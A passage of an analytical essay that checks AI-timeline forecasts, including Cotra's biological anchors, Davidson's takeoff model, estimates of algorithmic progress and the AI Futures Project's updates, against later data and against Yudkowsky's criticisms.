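A shortage of memory should affect the 85% estimate less than the 75% one, because the 85% is for a 2033 machine, which will presumably have more memory and has to run the AGI at only a fifth of human speed. Someone who took the corrections seriously might therefore have lowered the 75% and left the 85% almost unchanged. Byrnes changed neither, so either the corrections moved his estimates by less than a few points or he didn't reconsider the two claims separately. He said only that the numbers still "roughly" matched his beliefs, and a small change might not show in estimates given in steps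 of five points.

His explanation is possible, but a fall to about 70% would have been easier to believe. Memory size was one of the three things he had checked before concluding that the PC was enough, and he had just raised his limit for it to four times what the card can hold. But he said clearly what he had got wrong, named the commenter who corrected him about Peek, and explained why he hadn't changed the number, and nobody could make this criticism without those notes.

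### What he has added since

In June 2025 Byrnes repeated the estimate and extended it to training. He guessed that something like one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch as well as run it, though training might take many months. He gave no probability this time.

Someone who accepts the 75% claim should give the training claim a lower probability, because training within months takes a much more powerful card than running the AGI does. His own ratio for people implies that training takes about 20 times the compute of a year's work, so a card that can only just run an AGI at human speed would need about 20 years to train one. The training claim therefore depends on the unexplained factor of 100. If an AGI needs 10¹² FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴, the card could do the same 20 years of learning in about three months, provided that memory doesn't slow it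 down.

Byrnes returned to that factor in December 2025 with an example added to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly on a PC struggled to reach full speed even at 3 gigahertz. Less faithful imitations ran well in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, although some games needed special fixes. The perfect version therefore needed about 120 times the clock speed of the good-enough one, close to the factor of 100 that Byrnes had given without justification.

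The match is probably a coincidence, and the example supports Byrnes's general idea better than it supports the number. The example compares a perfect imitation of the console with a rough one, but Carlsmith's estimate was already a rough imitation, since it counts one to 100 FLOP for each spike and ignores nearly all of the cell's chemistry. So some of the saving may already be in the figure that Byrnes wants to divide by 100. Even the rough imitation of the console needed about eight times the console's clock speed. People who believe in a large saving will notice examples of large savings, so finding one is weak evidence. Byrnes called the example a fun illustration and left his probabilities unchanged, which seems right.

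Language models that run on a gaming PC don't directly test Byrnes's claim either, because he expects a von Neumann-level AGI to use a different method. If one of them did original science at that level and at human speed, the claim would be true whatever the method. Short of that, steady improvement in small models would show that engineers can get much more out of one card than they used to, which is slight evidence for the claim. But we would expect some improvement even if human-level AGI needs 100 cards, so it shouldn't move anyone's estimate far from 75%.

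## A forecast of required compute, checked after six years

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his estimate of the brain's running compute to forecast when somebody could afford to train *transformative AI*. She meant a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies were running. Nobody knows yet whether she was right about the date or the compute. But she also had to assume how fast spending would grow and how fast hardware and algorithms would improve, and we can now compare those assumptions with data.

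### Six guesses about training compute

In 2022, Epoch AI summarised Cotra's draft report, which runs to over 200 pages. Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she looked at what it took to produce one. Since it isn't obvious what should count as the brain's training, she used six answers, called *biological anchors*, and weighted each.

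| Anchor | What training requires | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
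| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first nerve cells | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of them | More than the anchors imply | | 10% |

For the three neural network anchors, Cotra assumed a model that does about as much computation as a brain in each *subjective second*, the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person does in one second. She gave it the ratio of parameters to computation that existing networks have, and used measured trends to estimate how many training examples so many parameters need. The total is then

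FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term, the *horizon length*, is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. About a second of data may be enough for a model that predicts the next word, but a model that learns to run research projects might need months of data to judge each change. Cotra considered this her largest uncertainty. Her median estimate of required compute rises about 300-fold with each step from a short to a medium to a long horizon.

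She adjusted the biological figures where they seemed implausible. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Her median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's and because a very low requirement would mean that AI systems that already existed should have been transformative.

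If we add up the weights from the top of the table, we pass 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so her median is near 3×10³⁴ FLOP. The last row allows for doubt about the model by setting aside 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. She made no separate allowance for every anchor being too high, though the weight on the lifetime anchor partly covers that possibility.

### From compute to dates

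Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025, and used these rates afterwards:

- Spending doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
- Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

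Adding the three growth rates, in doublings per year, gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3. *Effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, therefore grows by a factor of 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5 per year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude.

A single division gives nearly the same date as Cotra's full model. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher, and at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, it would be reached in about 29 years, in 2049. This calculation ignores her limits and the faster spending before 2025. The full model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 15% by 2036, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

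She thought the model overestimated the probability of very early arrival, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the probability of arrival by the later dates, because researchers would eventually find other methods. Both corrections would have narrowed the range of dates.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

Two years later she had moved her probabilities for transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her odds for 2036 had gone from 15:85 to 35:65. She worked out that this implied she had judged everything she had learned since 2020 to be about three times as likely if transformative AI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't.

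Her main reasons, roughly in order of importance, were:

1. An AI that automates most of AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to AIs that can automate the rest of science. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does.
2. The first such AI wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training on short tasks might be enough.
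3. Scaling up a language model to roughly the size of the brain might therefore work, and she gave this possibility explicit weight.
4. Useful AI attracts more money and researchers, and may do some of the research itself, so progress could speed up.
5. Larger models had kept getting better, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters expected.
6. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

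The sixth reason is the easiest to quantify. At 2.5 times per year, an error of nearly a factor of ten in the starting point equals about two and a half years of growth. The first two reasons concern what has to be trained, so some of the factor of three comes from choosing an easier target and isn't new evidence about the compute needed for the system she described in 2020.

Some evidence pointed the other way. Companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she expected, and a new study had found that large models need more training data than she had assumed.

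Her revision moved the date earlier, but none of the six reasons for it corrected her figure for past algorithmic progress, the input that now looks most wrong. A reader asked that year whether she still assumed that required compute halved every two and a half years, since newer data suggested it halved every year.

Other readers found a problem by comparing Cotra's probabilities for different dates. They imply that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, it has a (50 − 35)/65 = 23% chance of arriving in the next four years, but if it hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only a (60 − 50)/50 = 20% chance of arriving in the next ten. Cotra replied that the spending boom can't last, and that the yearly chance should fall when it ends. One reader agreed but pointed out that she would have to be very sure the boom ends around 2040 to justify so sharp a drop. Anyone who forecasts probabilities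 for several dates can calculate these conditional probabilities before publishing.

Cotra also said she might be changing her forecast too little, because large changes would make people doubt her earlier judgement, or too much, because most of her friends expected AI soon. She expected the numbers to be volatile.

More recently she has made forecasts that resolve within a year. She registered predictions for 2025 in December 2024, and on 14 January 2026 she made predictions about AI progress in 2026. By early March she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative. By then she worked at METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take human experts.

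### Davidson's model and Crox's check

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. His version keeps her three parts (the compute required, algorithmic progress and affordable compute) but lets AI affect the other inputs. As AI systems take over more tasks, they attract investment and do some of the research on chips and algorithms, which produces better AI systems. In an example from Open Philanthropy's summary, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

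Davidson's central estimate was that an AI able to do every task would take 10³⁶ effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He estimated that an AI able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, would take four orders of magnitude less. Scott Alexander explains in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* that Davidson expected going from 20% to all tasks to take about three years.

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. The model's original settings make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.5 per year, the same as our figure for Cotra. Epoch had measured a factor of about 12 per year, with physical compute growing by a factor of four to five and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year.

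Crox also changed the requirement. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. By his estimate they had about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and Davidson's curve puts full automation a little over five orders of magnitude beyond the 2.5% level. That lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2×10³². His dates for full automation of the economy show how much each change matters:

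| | Requirement 10³⁶ | Requirement 2×10³² |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for a slowdown, because at the current pace a single company would need to spend close to a trillion dollars around 2030. The slowdown and his more pessimistic scenario bring his average to 2030.

The two changes rest on evidence of very different quality. Epoch estimated the growth rates from many models over several years. The 2.5% is Crox's judgement, based on tests of programming and research tasks and on interviews with researchers, and he admits that it is hard to ground in data. He used 1% and 10% in other scenarios and says 0.25% or 15% would also be possible. The change in growth rates alone moves the date by about five years, and the 2.5% alone moves it by about eight.

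Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), using Crox's comparison. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but that date also depends on the lower compute requirement. With the growth rates alone, the model gives late 2034.

Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about nearly everything except algorithmic progress. More compute drove the improvement in AI, as she expected, and researchers can still measure better algorithms as a multiple of compute. He thinks her date of 2050 is about 20 years too late, but no outcome has yet shown that it is wrong. The growth rates are the only part of her model that has failed a test against data. Alexander compares her date with what informed people believe in 2026, and many of them have changed their minds because of the same growth rates. If transformative AI arrives before 2030,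 something Cotra gave an 8% chance will have happened, which is embarrassing but possible for a calibrated forecaster.

### How a wrong growth rate compounds

Alexander also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. That looks like a slip, because 3.6 is his earlier figure for the measured growth in physical compute. Cotra's three rates multiply to 2.5, and Crox gives the same number for Davidson. The models were therefore further off than Alexander suggests.

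This is how the errors grow over six years, with Alexander's measured rates, which are slightly lower than Crox's:

| Input | Cotra's rate per year | Measured rate per year | Shortfall after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | about 140 times |
| Physical compute | 1.9 | 3.6 | about 50 times |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 10.8 | about 7,000 times |

The first row applies to 2020–2026. The second overstates Cotra's error for that period, because she expected spending to grow faster until 2025. But if both gaps lasted six years, the gap in physical compute would matter nearly as much as the one in algorithms. Alexander thinks Cotra was close on spending and price, and points out that neither she nor Davidson allowed for training runs getting longer. Algorithmic progress is still the largest error in a single input.

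If we put the measured rates into the simplified model, which has to cover 11.5 orders of magnitude from 2020, we get:

| Rates | Growth per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 2.5 | 2049 |
| Measured physical compute, Cotra's algorithms | 4.8 | 2037 |
| Cotra's physical compute, measured algorithms | 5.6 | 2035 |
| All measured | 10.8 | 2031 |

Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current opinion. In this simplified version, that correction removes 14 of the 18 years, which roughly supports his claim, although correcting physical compute alone would have removed 12. The last row also assumes that growth stays at its recent pace for 11 years, which Crox's point about money gives good reason to doubt.

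Cotra had warned readers, in a passage Alexander quotes, that of the model's four main parts she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". She relied mostly on one paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, and found that the newest needed about 44 times less compute, which is a halving roughly every 16 months. Researchers had optimised directly for this kind of test, and nobody could do so for transformative AI, so Cotra slowed the rate to one halving every two to three years. She wrote that some readers would prefer to raise the rate instead.

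Most of the error came from relying on that paper rather than from her adjustment to its rate. The paper's rate, a halving every 16 months, gives a gain of 23 times over six years, and her slower rate gives five times. Tripling every year gives about 730 times. Her adjustment therefore accounts for a factor of four in the error, and the paper for a factor of 32. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already made the obvious improvements on it. According to Alexander, later work found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on how hard the task is.

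The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament made a milder version of the same mistake in 2022, when they predicted a halving every 1.6 years.

### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines a gain in efficiency by comparing two curves of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve so that developers reach the same capability with less compute, and the size of that shift is the gain. It is hard to measure because developers rarely train models with old and new methods under the same conditions, so researchers have to infer the gain from models that also differ in size and data.

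*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that are close together: Epoch's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a guess of four times per year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about three times per year from Gundlach and colleagues. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than three measurements of the same thing would be, because Amodei's figure is a guess, and Gundlach and colleagues started from the falling prices of openly available models, whereas Epoch looked at training compute.

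MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times per year. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, points out that the usual figure of three times comes from Ho and colleagues, who used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

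| Estimate | Based on | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Image classifiers, with her adjustment | 1.3 | 5 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 23 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 730 |
| Amodei | His own guess | 4 | 4,100 |
| MIRI, low | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 | 17 million |
| MIRI, high | The same | 60 | 47 billion |

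A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* objected that the high figures depend on two or three models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any competent successor would match them with far less. He expected that without those models, the method would give about the same answer as earlier work.

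The objection seems right for a forecast like Cotra's, which depends on how much improved methods help a developer build something new. That is harder than catching up with a wasteful competitor. The simplified model also supports the objection. If improved methods had multiplied effective compute by 60 each year from 2023, on top of the measured growth in physical compute, developers would have reached 3×10³⁴ effective FLOP in the summer of 2026. No AI system has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so either 60 is the wrong rate or the requirement is higher.

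But three times per year may be too low for recent years, because it leaves out most of the later training stages, which improved quickly from 2024. Crox considers ten times per year possible for that reason. The gain may also not be a single number, since some methods help large models much more than small ones. For a forecast today, a median of three or four with a 90% interval from about two to ten seems reasonable. Compounded over six years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of more than 15,000. That is more than the 300-fold gap between Cotra's short- and medium-horizon anchors, but less than the 100,000-fold gap between the short- and long-horizon ones.

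### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he expected a new kind of AI to make the anchors irrelevant. Two other critics accepted the method's structure but criticized particular inputs.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's result mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford even a simulation of evolution. He added briefly that her figure for algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. He approved of her admitting how little time she had spent on that figure, but thought she had spent her time on the wrong things.

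He seems to have been right that so long a report could depend on one or two numbers, but wrong about which assumption would fail. In the simplified model, prices and algorithms each contribute 0.4 doublings per year, and doubling the speed of either moves the date from 2049 to 2042. But Cotra knew less about algorithms. She had looked harder at prices, and her sources on algorithms gave halving times ranging from 13 to 36 months. An author deciding what to research next should estimate how far the answer would move across the plausible range of each input. By that measure, algorithmic progress would have ranked near the top.

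Readers argued most about the anchors for required compute. Alexander thinks the choice between horizons hardly matters when the whole distance is about 12 orders of magnitude, but that depends on the growth rate. The short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that gap takes 13 years at growth of 2.5 times per year, which matters a good deal, but only five years at 10.8 times per year. Faster growth therefore makes the forecast date less sensitive to errors in the requirement.

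Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, made the other criticism in 2022. He guessed correctly that algorithmic progress would be faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. Her model used a wide distribution for the required compute but single, fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of compute, which affect how soon that requirement can be met. He thought these fixed values made the model overconfident.

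A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the requirement has a 25% chance of being 10³² FLOP, a 50% chance of being 3×10³⁴ and a 25% chance of being 10³⁷. We start from 10²³ FLOP in 2020. We first fix growth at 2.5 times per year, then allow two alternatives in which the exponent grows half as fast (1.6 times per year) or twice as fast (6.25 times per year).

| Requirement | Growth 6.25 (25%) | Growth 2.5 (50%) | Growth 1.6 (25%) |
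|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² (25%) | 2031 | 2043 | 2065 |
| 3×10³⁴ (50%) | 2034 | 2049 | 2078 |
| 10³⁷ (25%) | 2038 | 2055 | 2090 |

With fixed growth, only the middle column is possible, and the dates run from 2043 to 2055. With all three columns, they run from 2031 to 2090. The median is 2049 in both cases, but the chance of a date before 2040 rises from zero to 25%. Someone planning for the next 20 years would care far more about that change than about the median.

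The range widens unevenly because the calculation divides by the growth rate. Doubling the rate brings the middle date forward by about 14 years, while halving it pushes the date back by 29. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore produces a long tail of late dates as well as more early ones. A forecaster could have followed Hobbhahn's advice and still have left what happened out of the range, since even the fast column in this example is well below the measured 10.8.

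Hobbhahn also wanted to let the rates change over time, and there is some evidence that they do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. Growth in METR's measurements sped up by 40% in October of that year. Scores can rise faster even if effective compute doesn't, so this doesn't show that algorithmic progress became nearly twice as fast. Physical compute, at least, has kept growing at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold per year in 2024 and 2025, though that includes the chips that serve its customers.

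### A forecast revised on a schedule

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but estimates how much is required from the performance of existing systems instead of from the brain. Its model forecasts when AI will become an *automated coder*, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The model uses METR's measurements to relate effective compute to the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. The group estimates how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete, and the model calculates the required compute and the date.

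The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a plan to revise the forecasts every quarter. In the three months since the model came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The update gives a new version of METR's measurements as the first reason for these changes.

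Revising a forecast on a schedule makes it harder to revise only when the news is flattering. The AI Futures Project also grades its old predictions, including those that its own mistakes affected. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that programming ability was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central forecast from April 2025, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the group published at the time, which contained an error.

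The next update came out in August 2026, and the dates barely changed. Most of the work went into finding other ways to set the requirement, because the authors had come to distrust task length. Nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. One of the two new methods extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

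A simple version of the second method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If AI currently speeds programmers up by only 4%, which he considers about the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation takes nearly nine doublings and gives spring 2030.

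Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He moved his forecast to one month before the model's and became slightly more confident in it. This counts as a revision even though his median hardly changed. Before August, his date depended on a method with known weaknesses. If the new methods had given 2027 and 2034, he would have had to widen his range. Because they agreed with the first method, he had less reason to fear that it had misled him.

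We can estimate how much narrower his range should be with the formula for correlated estimates. If the errors of the three methods have a correlation of 0.5, the methods are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones, and the interval shrinks by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. If his 90% interval had reached three years on either side of the median, it would now reach about two and a half. For normally distributed errors, the chance of an automated coder arriving more than three years after the median would fall from 5% to 2%. A report that gave only the median would leave out this change, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for a late arrival.

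The correlation may well be higher than 0.5. All three methods use the same model of how effective compute will grow, so an error there affects every date. The same people also chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results first, but they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple version before he settled on his numbers. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months comes partly from Lifland and another researcher, while the employee surveys he cites suggested about three and a half months.

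His co-authors were more cautious about the model. Brendan Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80% because they felt too confident. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model. He had done the same with an earlier version, moving its median for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030. He now thinks 2030 was the better forecast, though that case hasn't fully resolved. Few forecasters have even this much evidence of how their allowance for model error turned out. Because the new model has had more testing, he made a smaller adjustment this time.

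The authors also clarified in August that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, without governments or companies slowing it down. They hadn't applied this assumption consistently before, so the change may explain part of any difference from earlier dates.

Readers can check Kokotajlo's added confidence against his later updates. His median moved by more than a year between the first version of the model and the April update. Moves that large should now be less common if he is right to be more confident. If they continue in the quarterly updates, his range was too narrow, regardless of when the automated coder arrives.

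## What cannot be known about a system that does not yet exist

Forecasters can correct an estimated growth rate with better data, but they can't measure a machine that doesn't exist. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), Yudkowsky argued that forecasts like Cotra's fail no matter how careful their estimates of the brain's computation are. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, starting with Moravec in 1988 and ending with Open Philanthropy in 2020.

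### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky says the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute they would need at each level of knowledge. The compute needed falls as knowledge grows, and somebody can build the AI once it drops to the amount available. We can graph the available compute, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about how much compute each level of knowledge would require. We therefore can't work out the date from the graph of available compute alone.

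Forecasters hope to use the brain's computation to estimate how much computation human-level AI will need. Yudkowsky points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about food and electricity to see that brains and chips use energy in unrelated ways. He expects them to use computation in equally unrelated ways, and he thinks comparing their computation sounds more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

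Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody who calculated, in about 2006, that evolution had performed about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky rejected the figure without knowing what would replace it, because rerunning evolution assumes no idea how to design a mind, and researchers were bound to learn something. He estimates that modern training methods have since lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude. Forecasters who expect to revise an estimate in a particular direction should do so immediately, so anyone who used 10⁴³ as a median should already have lowered it.

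Moravec is a weaker example because the date he predicted may not have passed. In the essay, he predicts strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain's 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, and no such AI followed. But commenters who checked Moravec's book found that he expected this much power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 computer by 2030, and that he wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028.

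The comparison with watts is also inexact because a program that reproduced the brain's computation would do what the brain does, while a machine that used 20 watts might not. An estimate of the brain's computation can therefore show that some amount of computing is enough to match the brain, but an estimate of its power use can't show that about watts.

Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, has a sillier version of Yudkowsky's comparison. A Victorian scientist sees that the Moon travels through space and predicts that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. He starts from a 200-metre ship in 1858, assumes that ship length doubles every 18 years, badly underestimates the Moon's size, and gets 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Making a ship longer doesn't replace an understanding of space travel, but Alexander notes that compute can partly replace understanding, since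 somebody with enough of it could rerun evolution until something intelligent came out.

### What Karnofsky and Cotra replied

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method limits the date of transformative AI without pinpointing it. Cotra had estimated when one expensive way of building such AI would become affordable. Somebody might find a cheaper way first, so her median is a soft upper limit. Karnofsky had made the same case to sceptics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he accepted most of the weaknesses people had pointed out.

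Yudkowsky argues in his essay that the limit holds only if the compute-intensive method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT probably would work, given enough compute and decades of further invention.

They disagree mainly about how likely the expensive method is to work once somebody can afford it. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being affordable by 2052. If it would then have an 80% chance of working, the chance of transformative AI by 2052 is at least 40%. If it would have only a 20% chance of working, the chance is at least 10%. Cheaper methods can add to either figure, but we can't tell how much from the compute estimate.

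Yudkowsky has said both that Cotra's estimate is uninformative and that it is predictably too late. He imagines opponents objecting that these claims are inconsistent and asking him to choose one. He concedes that the objection has some merit, then separates the claims. He thinks we can learn very little from Cotra's method, and his own view of AI happens to imply earlier dates.

A new method could also delay the date. Moravec wrote before researchers thought of spending vast compute on a separate training phase, so deep learning turned out to need more compute than he had imagined. The next method might also need more than expected, or deep learning might stall and the next idea might take decades to arrive. Yudkowsky replies that methods have been moving from something like evolution, which learns by blind search, towards something like childhood, which takes far less compute. He admits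 that this is a clever argument for people who insist on using biology, and that he doesn't reason this way himself.

He also objected to treating better methods as a multiplier on compute. Chess partly supports both sides. Alexander quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. But Christiano also says that you basically can't scale the old algorithms up to modern performance. A multiplier therefore works well for estimating how much compute better methods would save on something people have already done, but much worse for estimating how much compute the old methods would need to do something new. Forecasting human-level AI requires the second kind of estimate.

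Cotra replied in the comments with her definition. The compute a task requires in a given year is the amount a large team of good researchers would buy under their best plan if they started that year with unlimited money and had two to five years to do the task. The team may invent new methods along the way, so the definition doesn't limit them to the starting year's technology. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, several years early with significantly more compute, though she wasn't sure how much more. The quantity is reasonably clear under this definition, but we can't measure it directly because nobody gets unlimited money.

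### No new method by 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that the break Yudkowsky expected had not happened by February 2026. The largest change since Cotra's report came around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more compute on each answer. Alexander doesn't think this change was big enough to count as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind.

This is evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but its strength depends on how soon he expected a new method to replace deep learning. Suppose one person thinks the chance of that happening in any year is 10%, and another thinks it is 2%. The chance of four years without a replacement is 0.9⁴ = 66% for the first and 0.98⁴ = 92% for the second, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.4 to 1 in favour of the second. Yudkowsky had also written that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might well use a method that some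 researchers already knew. He expected AGI to come by an unknown route if it arrived in 2040.

The judgement also depends on what counts as a break. Someone who had predicted a break could point to 2024 and claim success. Yudkowsky complained in advance that people looking back would always find some trend that had continued, though they could not have said beforehand which one.

Every system anyone has measured falls short of human-level AI, as Alexander acknowledges when he says that AGI doesn't exist yet. Deep learning may improve steadily until it reaches that level, or it may improve steadily for a while and stop short of it. The data would look the same in both cases until the improvement stopped, so what we have measured so far can't rule out that it will stop.

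Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that AI should arrive before Cotra's date because either deep learning succeeds quickly or researchers have decades to find something better. Alexander says that deep learning did succeed quickly. That seems premature for a system nobody has built, and the argument leaves out the case in which deep learning stalls and researchers take a long time to find a replacement.

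### Enough hardware and no software

The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence, but not that anybody will find the right software. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, in case engineers' designs are less efficient. Alexander points out that a Japanese supercomputer could already do 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. By Cotra's estimate, it could have run ten human-level AIs in 2022, but nobody had developed one.

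Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that turning a budget into a date assumes computing power is the bottleneck. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the task. They can use existing text to give it billions of attempts at predicting the next word, but nobody has a comparable supply of research projects with known results, and buying more chips doesn't create one.

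Comparing AI with small-brained animals gives a rough test of whether software follows once the hardware is there. Yudkowsky says that if it did, supercomputers in Moravec's day should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders. Karnofsky cites a later comparison by Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, who found that AI systems could apparently do the most impressive things he could identify in honeybees. Until about 2020, the largest models had been roughly the size of a honeybee's brain. But the honeybee comparison is weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on which abilities you choose. When Cotra judged DeepMind's StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee, Alexander asked which abilities she meant.

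We also can't infer from the brain how much energy the first working system will waste. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computation, and he is very confident that a better design is possible. But the first working system could be far less efficient than the brain. Yudkowsky says he knows much less about when researchers will find better methods than about whether such methods exist.

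An author can give separate probabilities to whether a given amount of computing power is enough and whether anyone will find the software to use it. Suppose she is 90% sure that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for human-level AI with the right software, and 40% sure that, if it is, somebody will find that software by 2040. She should then give a 36% chance that a human-level AI will be able to run on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 2040. If neuroscientists made her certain that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, that probability would rise only to 40%.

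### Choosing what to compare it with

To arrive at the 40%, forecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened. But any event belongs to many groups of similar events, and the frequencies differ from group to group. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

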